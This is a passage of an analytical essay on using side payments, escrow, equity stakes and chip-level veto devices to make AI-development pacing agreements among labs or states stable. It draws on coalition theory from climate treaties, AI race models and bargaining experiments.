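Here v(S) is what the coalition S is worth and Lᵢ is the leaving payoff of member i. Each member needs at least its leaving payoff, and they have only v(S) to divide. If the coalition passes, a simple rule holds it together, which is to pay each member its leaving payoff plus a share of whatever remains:

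Member i's share = Lᵢ + λᵢ × [v(S) − Σ Lᵢ]

The weights λᵢ cannot be negative and must add up to 1. The sharing rule resembles Nash's solution with bargaining weights, except that it uses what each member would get by leaving instead of its disagreement payoff. Eyckmans and Finus proved that the choice of weights does not affect which coalitions are stable. The members can therefore argue about fairness or bargain over the remainder without endangering the agreement.

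In the three-lab example, the labs are worth 100 together. Suppose their leaving payoffs are 55 for A, 30 for B and 20 for C, which add up to 105. No division of 100 can then keep all three in. Labs A and B could still sign without C, which would give the three labs 95 in total, only 5 less than a complete agreement. But if A and B split their gains equally, they would get 50 and 25, less than the 55 and 30 each could get as the outsider. Each lab would therefore prefer the other two to sign first.

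Now suppose the leaving payoffs are lower, at 50, 25 and 15. They add up to 90, so the test leaves 10 to spare.

| | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement payoff | 40 | 15 | 5 | 60 |
| Leaving payoff | 50 | 25 | 15 | 90 |
| Frozen lead, no payments | 66.7 | 25 | 8.3 | 100 |
| Shapley shares | 56.7 | 29.2 | 14.2 | 100 |
| Leaving payoff plus an equal share of the rest | 53.3 | 28.3 | 18.3 | 100 |

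The Shapley shares don't keep all three labs in, because C gets 14.2 and could get 15 by leaving. Splitting the spare 10 equally does keep them in. If pacing froze the labs' positions, A would have to pay 3.3 to B and 10 to C, a total of 13.3, compared with 10 under the Shapley value.

The Shapley value pays members according to what they contribute, which may have little to do with how tempted they are to leave. In a four-player example from Eyckmans and Finus, three of the players can form a coalition worth 9. Player a could get 3⅓ by leaving and player c could get 1, but the Shapley value pays a 2⅓ and c 3⅓. Player a therefore leaves, even though the coalition is worth 2⅓ more than the total needed to match what each member could get by leaving. Eyckmans and Finus's own rule keeps the three together and achieves 75.5 per cent of the highest possible total. Under the conventional rules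 they tried, the best stable coalition is a pair that achieves 45.3 per cent. No rule can keep all four players together, because that coalition is worth 1 less than the total needed to match what each could get by leaving.

One moral objection to the rule is that it pays a member more the more it would gain by leaving. The rule could also encourage waste, because a lab that expected to receive its leaving payoff would have a reason to raise it, for instance by keeping a data centre ready for a sudden return to full speed.

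In AI, a member's payoff from leaving would change with every new model or chip delivery, so members would probably want to revise the payments often. *Sticks and Carrots for the Design of International Climate Agreements with Renegotiations* (Weikard and Dellink, 2008) found that the payment rule is no longer optimal when members can renegotiate, because a payment that keeps a member in today also affects what that member can expect from later rounds.

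### Whether differences between members help

In the treaty models, the effect of inequality on agreement depends on whether members can pay each other. Without payments, inequality does little to help. A survey by Sartzetakis (2018) reports Barrett's finding that stable coalitions of unequal countries are about the same size as those of identical ones. Grabisch and colleagues describe a later model, by Yulia Pavlova and Aart de Zeeuw, that produces large coalitions, but these depend on including countries that contribute little to the common good.

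Coalitions achieve much more with payments. McGinty (2007), in *International environmental agreements among asymmetric nations*, simulated 20 unequal countries that could trade pollution permits. When the ratio of benefits to costs was one, stable coalitions closed 47 per cent of the gap in emissions between no cooperation and full cooperation, compared with 5 per cent when the countries were identical. They also captured 72 per cent of the possible gain in payoffs, compared with 9 per cent. Weikard (2009), in *Cartel Stability under an Optimal Sharing Rule*, concluded that large coalitions of unequal players may well be stable if they divide the gains by an optimal sharing rule.

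Colmer (2011), in *Asymmetry, optimal transfers and international environmental agreements*, varied the inequality among countries while keeping the averages the same. Participation and total welfare both increased with inequality, as long as the countries used the rule based on what each would get by leaving.

The gain comes from cutting emissions where it costs less. Colmer cites an estimate that the marginal cost of cutting emissions rises more than 50 times as fast in Japan as in China. If Japan pays for cuts in China, the two countries can cut far more for the same money than if each cuts at home. This makes the coalition worth more, and the extra value can cover what each member would get by leaving.

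AI developers probably could not gain as much from their differences as countries can when cutting carbon emissions. A tonne of carbon does the same damage wherever it comes from, so one country can cut emissions on another's behalf. But if the main danger in AI comes from the most capable model, the leading developer would have to restrain itself, however expensive that was, and could not pay a smaller lab to pause instead. Differences would help more if the danger depended on the total amount of risky research across the industry, because a lab that would lose a lot by pausing could then pay one that would lose little to pause in its place.

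### When one departure ends the agreement

In the analysis so far, the remaining members stay together after someone leaves. Grabisch and colleagues describe a 1990s model by Parkash Chander and Henry Tulkens in which a single departure instead breaks up the whole coalition, and every country goes back to acting alone.

This greatly weakens the temptation to leave, because a lab that quits no longer benefits from the others' restraint. Its leaving payoff falls to its disagreement payoff. In the three-lab example, the leaving payoffs become 40, 15 and 5, a total of 60. The labs then have 40 to spare instead of 10, and the Shapley shares keep all three in. The frozen lead also keeps all three in without payments, whereas C would otherwise have left.

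Whether side payments are necessary can therefore depend on what the remaining members would do after a departure. The weakness of the Chander and Tulkens assumption is that the remaining members may hurt themselves by breaking up. In the example, if C leaves, A and B can still get 75 together but would get only 55 if they separated, so C might well guess that they would stay together. Other economists have taken a middle position, in which a country considering leaving works out which others would follow it instead of assuming that all or none would.

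An exit cost also lowers the payoff from leaving. Grabisch and colleagues model four countries, three of them vulnerable to pollution and one not. Starting with no coalition, countries join or leave one at a time, and the more a country would gain from a move, the more likely it is to make it. With no exit cost, the process always ends with a coalition of two vulnerable countries. If the exit cost is at least 1.424, which is what the invulnerable country would otherwise gain by leaving, no country leaves a coalition of all four.

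An exit cost does not persuade any country to join, though. Even with the higher cost, the model's probabilities give an 81 per cent chance of ending with a coalition of only two. All four countries join only if the invulnerable one happens to join first. Grabisch and colleagues argue that farsighted countries would choose that order because the three vulnerable ones do better under it. But the invulnerable country ends up with exactly the 4.5 it could have had alone, so it has no particular reason to join first.

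In the paper's model, countries also decide whether to stay before receiving any share of the coalition's gains. Payments at that stage could not hold all four countries on their own, because on the paper's figures the four get 27.8 together, while their payoffs from leaving add up to 29.0. But with payments, an exit cost of about 0.3 per country would be enough, roughly a fifth of what is needed without them. Payments alone could hold three countries if one of them were the country that does not suffer from pollution, because the other two could afford to pay it. They could not hold a coalition of the three countries that do suffer from pollution.

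An AI lab that leaves the coalition might forfeit a deposit, or lose access to the chips or models that members supply to each other. Labs may agree more easily to a small deposit combined with side payments than to a deposit large enough to keep members in by itself.

### How well the theory fits AI

The small number of frontier developers is encouraging because, in the treaty example, three members can always sustain a coalition, and three would be a large share of such a small group.

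| Countries in total | Share of the possible gain that a treaty of three achieves |
|---|---|
| 3 | 100% |
| 4 | 67% |
| 6 | 32% |
| 10 | 12% |
| 20 | 3% |

When an agreement has only two parties, neither can leave and free-ride on it, because the agreement ends when one leaves. A deal between the United States and China alone, or between two dominant companies, could therefore pass the transfer test whenever it creates a surplus.

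The limit of three does not apply to every problem. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Co-operation*, found that three countries are too many to sustain full cooperation on some problems, while even 200 is a small number for others.

AI also differs from pollution in that a lab returning to full speed while its rivals hold back might take most of the market from them. A country that leaves a climate treaty saves some money, but it does not take over the other members' economies.

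Suppose, as in the earlier two-developer example, that advanced AI is worth 100 to the winner and that the risk of disaster is 0.1 if everyone slows down. Three labs then have an expected 90 to share. Suppose also that the risk is 0.2 if one lab races while the others hold back, so the racing lab's expected payoff is 80 times its chance of winning. The test fails if the three labs' payoffs from leaving total more than 90, which happens when their chances of winning as the only racer add up to more than 90/80, or 1.125.

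If leaving did not improve a lab's chances, the three labs' chances would total 1. Payments can therefore keep all three in only if leaving raises their chances by no more than an eighth on average, for instance from 40 to 45 per cent. Being the only lab at full speed could easily raise a lab's chances by more than that. The limit is higher if a single racing lab is more dangerous. With a 0.5 risk of disaster, the chances could total as much as 1.8, because a lab that left would also be risking its own survival.

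This calculation assumes that the other labs keep holding back after one leaves, which they might not do for long. When a country leaves a climate treaty, the remaining members can keep cutting emissions and still benefit from their own cuts. A lab that kept holding back could lose everything to the one that left, so it would have a strong reason to start racing again. That makes the Chander and Tulkens assumption more believable for AI than for climate. A pacing agreement could even state that one departure releases everyone else, and the members would readily act on it.

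Such a clause would deter a lab from leaving only if the others noticed its departure before it had gained much of an advantage. The clause would also be less convincing if the leader was worried enough about safety to keep pausing alone. The others could then leave and still count on the leader's restraint, so a sincere promise to pause whatever happens would increase the payments needed to keep them in.

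Outsiders' actions also matter if they never join. Carraro and Siniscalco (1991), in an earlier version of their paper, found that large coalitions can be stable when each country's pollution has little effect on the others, or when foreign pollution barely changes the harm done by a country's own. Neither condition has a close counterpart in AI, where customers and researchers could move to whichever lab was still advancing.

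Members might do better by creating benefits that outsiders cannot share. If forming a coalition harms outsiders, they want to join. Weikard (2005), in a working-paper version of his article on cartels, found that in such cases the only stable cartel is the one that includes everybody. Eyckmans and Finus give joint research as an example. It lowers members' costs, which puts outsiders at a disadvantage unless they can easily copy the results. If they can, they gain from the members' work and stay out.

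A pacing agreement could therefore offer members shared safety research, computing capacity or models that outsiders do not get. This may not be enough to bring everyone in, because members that still compete for customers can lose from one another's improvements. Eyckmans and Finus note that, for this reason, adding a firm to a research coalition can reduce the members' total earnings. The shared benefits might also make members more capable, which would undo some of the slowdown they were meant to secure. Sharing safety research that does little to improve capabilities would best avoid this problem, but much of that research's value to the world comes from letting outsiders use it too.

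## Models of AI races: sharing the prize and keeping the promise

In the coalition models, a lab chooses only whether to sign and whether to stay. A lab in a race also chooses how many precautions to skip, and it tends to skip more when losing would be much worse than winning. Sharing the winnings narrows that gap, so it can make the race safer as well as compensate the loser. But by the time the winnings are due, the winner may be strong enough to break its promise to share them.

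### What the loser receives

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, there is a disaster and every team gets nothing.

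A successful winner gets 1, and each loser gets 1 − e, where e is the teams' "enmity". When e is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, and when e is 0, the team does not mind who wins.

Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. The trailing team can still win if it sets its safety more than Δ below the leader's. If the leader's safety is s, winning this way is worth almost s − Δ to the trailing team, and losing is worth (1 − e)s. The leader can raise its safety until these are equal, at

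s = Δ / e

or at 1 if the formula gives more than that. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety of only 0.3, so a disaster is more likely than not. Halving the enmity doubles the safety to 0.6. Averaged over two teams with capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 2, the same change cuts the risk of disaster from 42 to 23 per cent.

Armstrong and his co-authors suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects. They do not consider payments, but their reasoning extends easily to a winner that gives the loser a fixed share of the prize. In the table, the prize is assumed to be 100, the lead is 0.3, and the loser would get nothing without the share.

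| Share promised to the loser | Leader's safety | Leader expects | Trailing team expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.30 | 30.0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.34 | 30.4 | 3.4 |
| 20% | 0.40 | 32.0 | 8.0 |
| 30% | 0.53 | 36.8 | 15.8 |
| 40% | 0.90 | 54.0 | 36.0 |

The leader gains from each of these promises, because the lower risk of disaster outweighs the share it gives away. But a token share achieves almost nothing, and most of the benefit comes as the share approaches 41 per cent, where the race becomes completely safe.

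These figures depend on teams choosing their level of safety once and responding exactly to the payoffs, which is probably unrealistic for a real company. They also depend on the winner paying as promised.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to this model a promise that the winner will donate a share of its profits to good causes instead of paying the loser. The promise takes effect only if every competitor signs. The donation makes the race safer because it reduces both the gain from winning and the loss from losing, provided the firms put some value on what the donation achieves.

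If each firm values a donated dollar at half of one it keeps, a leader with the same 0.3 lead has to pledge 82 per cent of its profits to make the race fully safe. It then expects the equivalent of 59 per cent, the same as if it paid 41 per cent to its rival. The clause would still be worthwhile for this leader if it valued a donated dollar at only 23 cents. It is doubtful that a company with shareholders to answer to would value it even that highly, and this is probably the model's weakest assumption.

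A leader whose lead is at least as large as the enmity is already fully safe, so the clause costs it money without benefiting it. The leader benefits most in a close race. This fits the finding by Bova and colleagues that firms will accept a wider range of clauses as competition becomes more dangerous.

The paper also argues that early pledges are credible, because firms that learn who is ahead will usually still prefer the clause to having none. This suggests that the leader will not withdraw during the race, but it does not give the winner a reason to pay afterwards, when the donation can no longer improve safety. Bova and his co-authors acknowledge that a winner might even have the power to disrupt legal proceedings against it.

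### Why fear of disaster may not be enough

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), two identical developers each decide when to deploy advanced AI. The first to deploy pays a cost I. With probability π, the AI is safe, and the first developer gets a fraction 1 − S of its value V while the second gets the remaining fraction S. If the AI is unsafe, both lose D.

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) uses the same set-up and gives the value at which each developer would rather go first than second:

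V = I / [(1 − 2S)π]

The cost of a disaster, D, does not affect when developers deploy. A developer that waits suffers the disaster anyway if its rival deploys, so the danger gives it no reason to let the rival go first. The loser's share, however, can delay deployment considerably.

Suppose deploying an AI costs 10, the AI has a 0.8 chance of being safe, and a disaster would cost each developer 100. If the loser of the race gets nothing, the developers rush to deploy once the AI is worth 12.5, although deploying has a negative expected payoff until it is worth 37.5. If the loser gets a quarter of the AI's value, the rush starts at 25. The developers wait until deployment is worth the risk only when the loser gets 40 per cent.

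The 2026 paper proposes that pairs of developers share intellectual property and the gains from joint work, and verify each other's compliance without a third-party arbiter. But the developers in its model all have the same costs, so the formula cannot show which of two unequal developers should pay.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* models a race between a leading and a trailing country and finds four possible situations. If both fear a catastrophe enough, both pause. If neither does, both race, especially when they are nearly level. In between, the two may face a trust problem, in which each would pause if it were sure the other would too. Or the leader may be willing to pause, while the trailing country races in the hope of using the pause to overtake the leader.

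A side payment would be most useful in the last situation. The leader already wants to pause, and the trailing country is giving up only a slim chance of winning, so the price could be low. The paper also finds that a smaller advantage for the winner makes a mutual pause possible at lower levels of fear. Sharing the prize would reduce that advantage, although the paper takes its size as given and doesn't let the countries negotiate it. The paper also allows only a complete pause or a race, so it is of little use for analyzing a modest slowdown.

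*Cooperating against Catastrophe* suggests that some pacing could happen without payments. In the model, two firms choose their speed at every moment while safety research advances at a fixed rate, and the risk of disaster grows as the more capable firm gets further ahead of safety. In the pacing equilibrium, the leader races to a chosen distance beyond the safe level and then stops until safety research or its rival catches up, while the trailing firm races throughout. Only the leader gives anything up, namely part of its lead, so this is close to the ceiling described earlier, under which the trailing developer might owe the leader money. The leader stops even without payment because stopping protects its own future profits.

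When the risk is low, this equilibrium does not exist and both firms race. When the risk is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium. At intermediate levels either can happen, and a payment might help the firms settle on pacing, though the model does not include payments. The model's weakest assumption is probably that safety advances at a fixed rate whatever the firms do, since the main argument for pacing is that it gives developers time to do more safety work.

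The models differ on whether developers should know each other's progress. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, with two teams, an enmity of 1 and capabilities between 0 and 2, the risk of disaster is zero when neither team knows its own or its rival's capability. The risk rises to 33 per cent when each team knows only its own capability, and to 42 per cent when both teams know both. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* concludes instead that hidden capabilities make pacing harder, because a firm can build a lead before its rival notices.

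The difference arises because Armstrong's teams choose once and cannot react, so they can use information only to judge how much safety they must sacrifice to win. Firms that can change speed at any time can use information to respond to cheating, which seems much closer to the position of AI developers under an agreement.

### Rewards and penalties between developers

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models developers who reward each other by speeding up a rival's progress and punish each other by slowing it down. A developer might lend staff to a careful rival or share knowledge with it, or report a careless one to the authorities. Rewarding or punishing a rival also slows the developer that does it.

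The race in this model takes many rounds. Unsafe developers move faster than safe ones but may lose everything they have gained. If they are one and a half times as fast, safety is better for the group once the risk of that loss exceeds 33 per cent. But developers tend to copy whoever is doing well, which favours unsafe development until the risk reaches 78 per cent.

A generous reward can close much of that gap. If a developer can add 3 units to a safe rival's speed by giving up 1.5 of its own, rewarders can compete with unsafe developers once the risk reaches about 44 per cent. However, rewarders always lose out to safe developers that accept help and give none. A pacing agreement with voluntary side payments would probably have the same problem, so it would need to make them a condition of membership.

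Penalties have less of this weakness, and they can work even when they slow the punisher as much as the target. Han and colleagues find that penalties usually reduce unsafe behaviour more than rewards do. But when the risk is low, strong penalties also suppress fast development that would have been worthwhile, so the researchers prefer rewards when a technology's danger is still unknown.

These results are hard to apply to frontier AI because, in the model, a disaster ruins only the developer that skipped precautions. Rewarding developers with extra speed could also undo some of the slowdown, as shared research might.

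### Letting shares depend on whose forecast comes true

The models above assume that both parties agree on the risks and the odds. Real developers disagree, and *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) shows that disagreement can make a deal more attractive to both parties.

In one example, Alice and Bob are about to receive a cake of unknown colour. Alice is 90 per cent sure that it is red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it is green, though neither cares which colour it is. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30, so an equal split is worth 20 to each. If they agree instead that Alice gets it all when it is red and Bob gets it all when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer the second deal because each thinks they will probably get the whole cake.

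Critch and Russell prove a general version of this. Suppose two parties appoint an agent to act for both, such as a company, a robot or a jointly owned AI system. If the agent's policy can't be made better for one party without making it worse for the other, the weight the agent gives each party must change as events unfold. The agent multiplies each party's starting weight by the probability that party had assigned to what happened. If the parties begin with equal weights, and something happens that the leader thought 80 per cent likely and the trailing developer thought 40 per cent likely, the leader's interests then count twice as much as the trailing developer's.

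The same idea can make side payments cheaper. Suppose a trailing developer wants compensation worth 12. It thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that AI revenues will pass some very high level within five years, while the leader thinks the chance is 20 per cent. If the leader promises to pay 20 only if revenues pass that level, the trailing developer values the promise at 12, while the leader expects it to cost 4.

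A revenue share works this way to some extent, since it pays more when revenues are high. It suits a recipient that is more optimistic about AI revenues than the payer. If the leader is more optimistic, which seems at least as likely, it would expect to pay more than the recipient expects to receive, and a fixed sum would be better.

The theorem assumes that each party knows what the other believes and still disagrees after taking that into account. Of the theorem's assumptions, this is the most likely to fail between AI developers. If a leader with secret models offers to pay generously if some breakthrough occurs, the trailing developer should wonder whether the leader knows it won't occur. Payments also can't settle a disagreement about whether racing ends in catastrophe, because no one would be left to collect them. The parties could instead make payments depend on warning signs, such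 as whether a model shows a particular dangerous ability by a certain date.

Critch and Russell add that such contracts help only if the parties remain willing to honour them after the bets are settled. The loser has a strong incentive to break the contract.

### The commitment problem

A commitment problem exists when a deal fails because a party cannot bind itself to keep a promise it will later want to break. The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1995 that this is one reason states fight wars even though a settlement would leave both better off. A declining state may attack now because its rival cannot credibly promise to stay moderate once it is stronger. In 2006 Robert Powell generalised the argument, proposing that bargaining breaks down when power is about to shift so far and so fast that nothing the rising party can offer now would make up for what the declining party stands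 to lose.

A trailing developer that accepts a pacing agreement could be in the declining state's position. While it has a working programme, it can threaten to start racing again. As the pause goes on, its researchers may leave and its chips become outdated, until the threat is no longer credible. If the developer's compensation is due after that, the leader gains nothing by paying.

In the earlier example with two developers and a prize of 100, the trailing developer expected 14 from racing but only 9 from an agreement that locked in the leader's advantage, so it needed at least 5 in compensation. If the payment comes out of the leader's winnings, the leader owes it only if there is no disaster and the leader wins, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The leader must therefore promise at least 5 / 0.81, or about 6.2, and 18.5 if the developers are to gain equally. The leader will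 pay only if it would lose more by refusing than by paying.

The leader must promise more if the trailing developer doubts that it will pay. If the trailing developer thinks there is an even chance of payment, it needs a promise of 12.3. But a larger debt also gives the leader more reason to repudiate it, which is a reason for more doubt. If the trailing developer puts the chance of payment below 20 per cent, the leader would rather race than promise the amount required.

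The problem is milder between companies in one country, because courts can make the winner pay as long as the state remains more powerful than the winner. No court could enforce payment between the United States and China.

### Benefits that the leader can withhold

Some people conclude that a large sacrifice calls for power-sharing. This means giving others technology or control rights that change who holds power, such as a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or a veto over new training. Benefit-sharing, by contrast, gives them money, resources or access to AI without much changing who holds power.

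The argument is that most benefits last only as long as the giver wants them to, so the more a state gives up, the less reasonable it is to ask it to rely on goodwill. If China stopped its most advanced AI programme in return for access to American models, the United States could cut off the access at any time, and by then China might be years behind. A veto or a copy of the technology would give China some protection if that happened.

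The argument seems right about access and promised income, but it is weaker for money the recipient already holds. The distinction is blurred, because a large enough irrevocable payment is itself a source of power. The main objection is that whatever protects the recipient from betrayal also makes the recipient more dangerous if it cheats. For example, a state with the leader's weights can leave the agreement and continue from the leader's position. The leader would be giving up the advantage that many of its supporters want pacing to preserve, so it might prefer no deal.

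### Testing the remedies

Without sharing power, the parties can still change when and how the compensation is paid. The table applies several methods to the same locked-in agreement, on the assumption that both developers return to the original race if the trailing developer breaks its promise. The original race is worth 14 to the trailing developer.

| Compensation | Trailing developer gets by complying | Trailing developer gets by racing again |
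|---|---|---|
| Promise of 6.2 if the leader wins | 14 if the leader pays, 9 if not | 14 |
| Cash payment of 5 now | 14 | 19 |
| Escrow deposit of 5.6, released at the end | 14 | 14 |
| 6.2% stake in the leader, kept whatever happens | 14 | 17.5 |
| 20% stake in the leader, kept whatever happens | 25.2 | 25.2 |

**Payment in advance** means the trailing developer does not have to trust the leader, but the leader has to trust the trailing developer. The trailing developer does better by racing again once it has the 5. A larger payment does not help, because the trailing developer can keep the money either way. Payment in advance works only if the trailing developer simultaneously gives up something it cannot easily get back, such as its chips.

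**Escrow** deals with both sides' doubts. A neutral party holds the leader's money, then pays it to the trailing developer if that developer complies or returns it to the leader if not. The deposit has to be slightly more than 5 because a disaster might make it worthless before its release. Unreliable inspections also raise the required deposit. It more than doubles if inspectors catch only half of all violations and wrongly accuse one honest developer in twenty.

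Escrow's greatest limitation is that the leader can deposit only what it already has. Much of the prize is future profits and power, and a deposit that is small by comparison may not be enough to make the leader keep its promise. The holder must also be outside the leader's control, which would be hard to guarantee if the leader became as powerful as these models assume.

**Phased steps** put less at risk at any one time, but equal instalments may still fail. If the leader pays 0.5 at the start of each of ten stages, after the first payment the trailing developer has only 4.5 left to collect and could gain 5 by racing. The instalments have to match the rate at which the trailing developer loses its ability to race. If each stage of the pause reduces its gain from restarting by 0.5, the leader can safely pay 0.5 at the end of each stage. The trailing developer should at first halt its programme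 without dismantling it, so that it can restart if the payments stop.

Small early payments may also help establish a habit of paying. *The Windfall Clause* (2019) proposes that signatories owe modest sums as their profits approach windfall levels, to show that they intend to honor the clause and to test whether it works. But small payments made while a company still has rivals don't show that it will pay an enormous sum after beating them.

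Equity has an advantage over cash because the stake loses value if the race resumes. A 6.2 per cent stake is enough to compensate the trailing developer, but it deters racing only if a developer that races forfeits its shares. With a 20 per cent stake, complying is at least as good for the trailing developer as racing, even if it could race and keep the shares. The leader still expects 64.8, well above the 56 it would get without an agreement.

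On these numbers, a large stake is the best of the financial remedies, because it gives the trailing developer a reason to keep the agreement and nobody has to judge whether it complied. But the stake depends on company law, because the leader could dilute it by issuing new shares, refuse to pay dividends, or move its most valuable work into another company. A foreign government could confiscate the shares, so equity is much more promising between American companies than between rival states.

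Verification protects promises of restraint better than promises of payment. If inspectors find a secret training run, the other party can respond before it has fallen far behind. But a developer that has not been paid already knows it, and verification gives it no way to make the leader pay. Verification does help with a revenue share, because a dishonest leader could hide its income and an audit would reveal what it owes.

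### Shared control over hardware

A veto over the leader's chips would give the trailing party a threat that does not weaken over time. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, discuss a proposed device that would make this possible. The device, a secure processor attached to an AI chip, would verify what the chip is doing and could refuse to run computations that break agreed rules.

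Aarne and Petrie describe several ways to use the device. Each bloc of countries could hold the power to disable much of the others' AI computing. They do not expect countries to use this power often, but it would give countries that are behind some leverage to ask the leader to slow down or share technology. The device could also let other states run the leader's model privately, on terms the leader could not revoke, without letting them copy the weights. This would avoid the usual weakness of access as compensation while giving away less than full power-sharing would.

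In the two-developer example, a veto is enough to make the leader pay if it threatens a loss of more than 6.2. A switch that turned off all of the leader's chips would threaten nearly the whole 100, so the trailing developer could demand far more than the original agreement gave it. A veto that covered only new kinds of training runs would give the trailing developer less power to do this, but Aarne and Petrie think it would be harder to build. They also warn that when several parties must approve each update to the rules, one of them could hold up the whole system by refusing to sign, in order to extract concessions.

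The device could support two kinds of agreement. If it only reports violations, a country that leaves the agreement can immediately use all its chips, so the agreement could collapse into a very fast race. If it enforces the rules, no country can suddenly abandon them, though one that makes its own chips could leave gradually by producing unrestricted ones. But a country that found a way to defeat the enforcement might race ahead while its rivals' chips were still restricted.

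All this depends on a device that rival governments trust, and they do not yet have one. Aarne and Petrie think existing commercial designs would often be too insecure, and they propose joint design, supervised factories and detailed testing of a random sample of chips. If 1,000 chips were compromised, testing one in every thousand chips produced would give a 63 per cent chance of including at least one of them.

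To examine whether such agreements would last, they use a simple model of two powers. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each, and losing the race is worth 0, the same as a catastrophe. Winning is worth W, an uncontrolled race ends in catastrophe with probability p, and the first power to break the agreement wins the race with probability q. Neither has a reason to break it if

W × (1 − p) × q < 1

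Aarne and Petrie suggest that winning might be worth 1.5 and that the risk of catastrophe might be 10 per cent. The agreement then holds as long as the first to cheat has less than a 74 per cent chance of winning. They think quick detection could keep the chance below that. If winning is worth 2, the limit falls to about 56 per cent, so even a small head start could break the agreement.

They apply the same test to joining, and claim that even a leader with an 80 per cent chance of winning might sign. On their suggested figures it would not, because racing would be worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 to the leader and the agreement only 1. For the leader to sign, the risk of catastrophe would have to be about 17 per cent instead of 10, or the trailing power would have to make concessions, as they propose. A concession worth 0.08 would be enough, and would still leave the trailing power much better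 off than racing, which is worth only 0.27 to it, compared with 1 for the agreement. The weaker party compensates the stronger one here because the model's agreement treats them equally, which removes the leader's advantage.

The model probably makes agreements look more stable than they would be. Aarne and Petrie concede that states would rather lose to a human rival than die in a catastrophe, so losing should be worth more than 0, which makes racing less frightening. They also make an error that matters for the commitment problem. They say the agreement would hold whatever the odds of winning if the risk of catastrophe were at least 1/W, but their own inequality gives 1 − 1/W. With W at 1.5, the threshold is 33 per cent instead of 67, so a leader that had become certain of winning would keep its word only if it saw at least a one-in-three chance that breaking it would end in catastrophe.

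## Laboratory experiments and simulation games

The models above assume that the parties work out what each option is worth and act accordingly. Economists have tested parts of the theory by paying volunteers to bargain, form coalitions or prevent a shared loss. Participants respond to bargaining strength, but less than the theory predicts, and they favor equal division more than it predicts.

### Bargaining from unequal positions

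The most direct test gives two people a sum to divide and pays each a different amount if they fail to agree. In one such experiment, the disagreement payoffs changed at random from round to round, the subjects kept changing opponents, and everyone knew all the amounts. The experiment used two games. In the first, both subjects named a demand at the same time, and each received what they demanded if the two demands together did not exceed the sum. In the second, they bargained more freely.

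Under Nash's solution, an extra dollar of disagreement payoff adds 50 cents to a bargainer's share. The subjects responded about half as much as the theory predicts, or roughly 25 cents. Their response was similar in early and late rounds, and moderate changes in the stakes made little difference. Risk aversion could not explain this weaker response, but a simple model in which people also care about the other person's payoff could. Another possible reason is that an equal split is an obvious place to settle.

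If AI developers bargained this way, the leader would get much less than under Nash's equal division of the gains. The table applies the half-sized response to the two-developer example and to the two published sets of risk figures discussed with it.

| Risk of disaster if they race, and if they agree | Payoffs from racing (leader, trailing) | Equal gains | Half-sized response |
|---|---|---|---|
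| 30%, 10% | 56, 14 | 66, 24 | 55.5, 34.5 |
| 15%, 0% | 68, 17 | 75.5, 24.5 | 62.8, 37.2 |
| 80%, 27% | 16, 4 | 42.5, 30.5 | 39.5, 33.5 |

In the first two rows, the leader would rather race than accept the share that the subjects' preference for equality would give it. A real leader would hold out for more, and the talks might fail if the trailing developer thought the demand unfair. In the last row, this preference does no harm, because racing is so dangerous that almost any division is better. A preference for equality is therefore most likely to block a deal when the leader is far ahead and the parties think the race is fairly safe.

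Experiments on outside options give mixed results. In the turn-taking model, an offer of 20 from a larger company doesn't change the share of a trailing developer that expects 24 from the bargain. Economists had often treated such an offer as a disagreement payoff, which would raise the developer's share to 27. *An outside option experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) compared the two approaches, and the turn-taking model did relatively well.

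*A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options* (Kahn and Murnighan, 1993) varied the cost of delay, the chance that the talks would end, the order of moves and the outside options in combination. The theory's predictions largely failed, and the bargainers often ended up with less in total than they could have had. Players without an outside option demanded more than predicted, and those with one seemed to expect this. Behaviour still tended to differ more where the theory predicted bigger differences, so the theory may predict whether a payment will rise or fall better than it predicts the payment's size.

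A party may also lose goodwill by building up an outside option purely for leverage. In a trading experiment, sellers could invest in an alternative that added nothing to the value of the trade. The results broadly supported the idea that buyers care less about a seller whose investment looks opportunistic, whereas a theory of selfish bargainers predicts that the seller benefits from investing. A lab that kept a data centre in reserve to raise its payoff from leaving might provoke the same reaction.

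Overconfidence can prevent agreement too. In *Does Overconfidence Lead to Bargaining Failures?*, subjects performed either an easy or a hard task and then bargained. Bargaining failed more than three times as often after the easy task, presumably because more people thought they had done well and deserved a larger share. Failures were especially common when the surplus was low. When it was high, every pair that had done the easy task agreed, and most split the money equally. A modest slowdown with a small surplus would be more prone to this problem than a pause that both sides thought might save them from disaster.

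### Side payments and sharing rules

Bracht (2010), in *Contracting in the trust game*, tested side payments. In a trust game, an investor decides whether to hand over money that will grow, and an allocator decides how much to give back. In this version, the allocator could also offer to pay the investor for cooperating. When an efficient outcome was possible, participants reached it two-thirds of the time.

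That is a good result for such a simple device, but Bracht also found that fairness concerns and crowding out distorted the incentive. Crowding out occurs when a payment weakens a person's own willingness to cooperate. Similarly, a trailing developer that was ready to slow down for safety might start to treat slowing down as something to sell once the leader offered it money.

Larger groups also depart from the theory by paying more than the Shapley value to members that add nothing. In a coalition experiment with one big player and several small ones, players who added nothing still received on average a fifth of the full coalition's value. Many groups split the money equally, even though the players had partly earned their positions. The big player got a high payoff only when it left out one of the small players.

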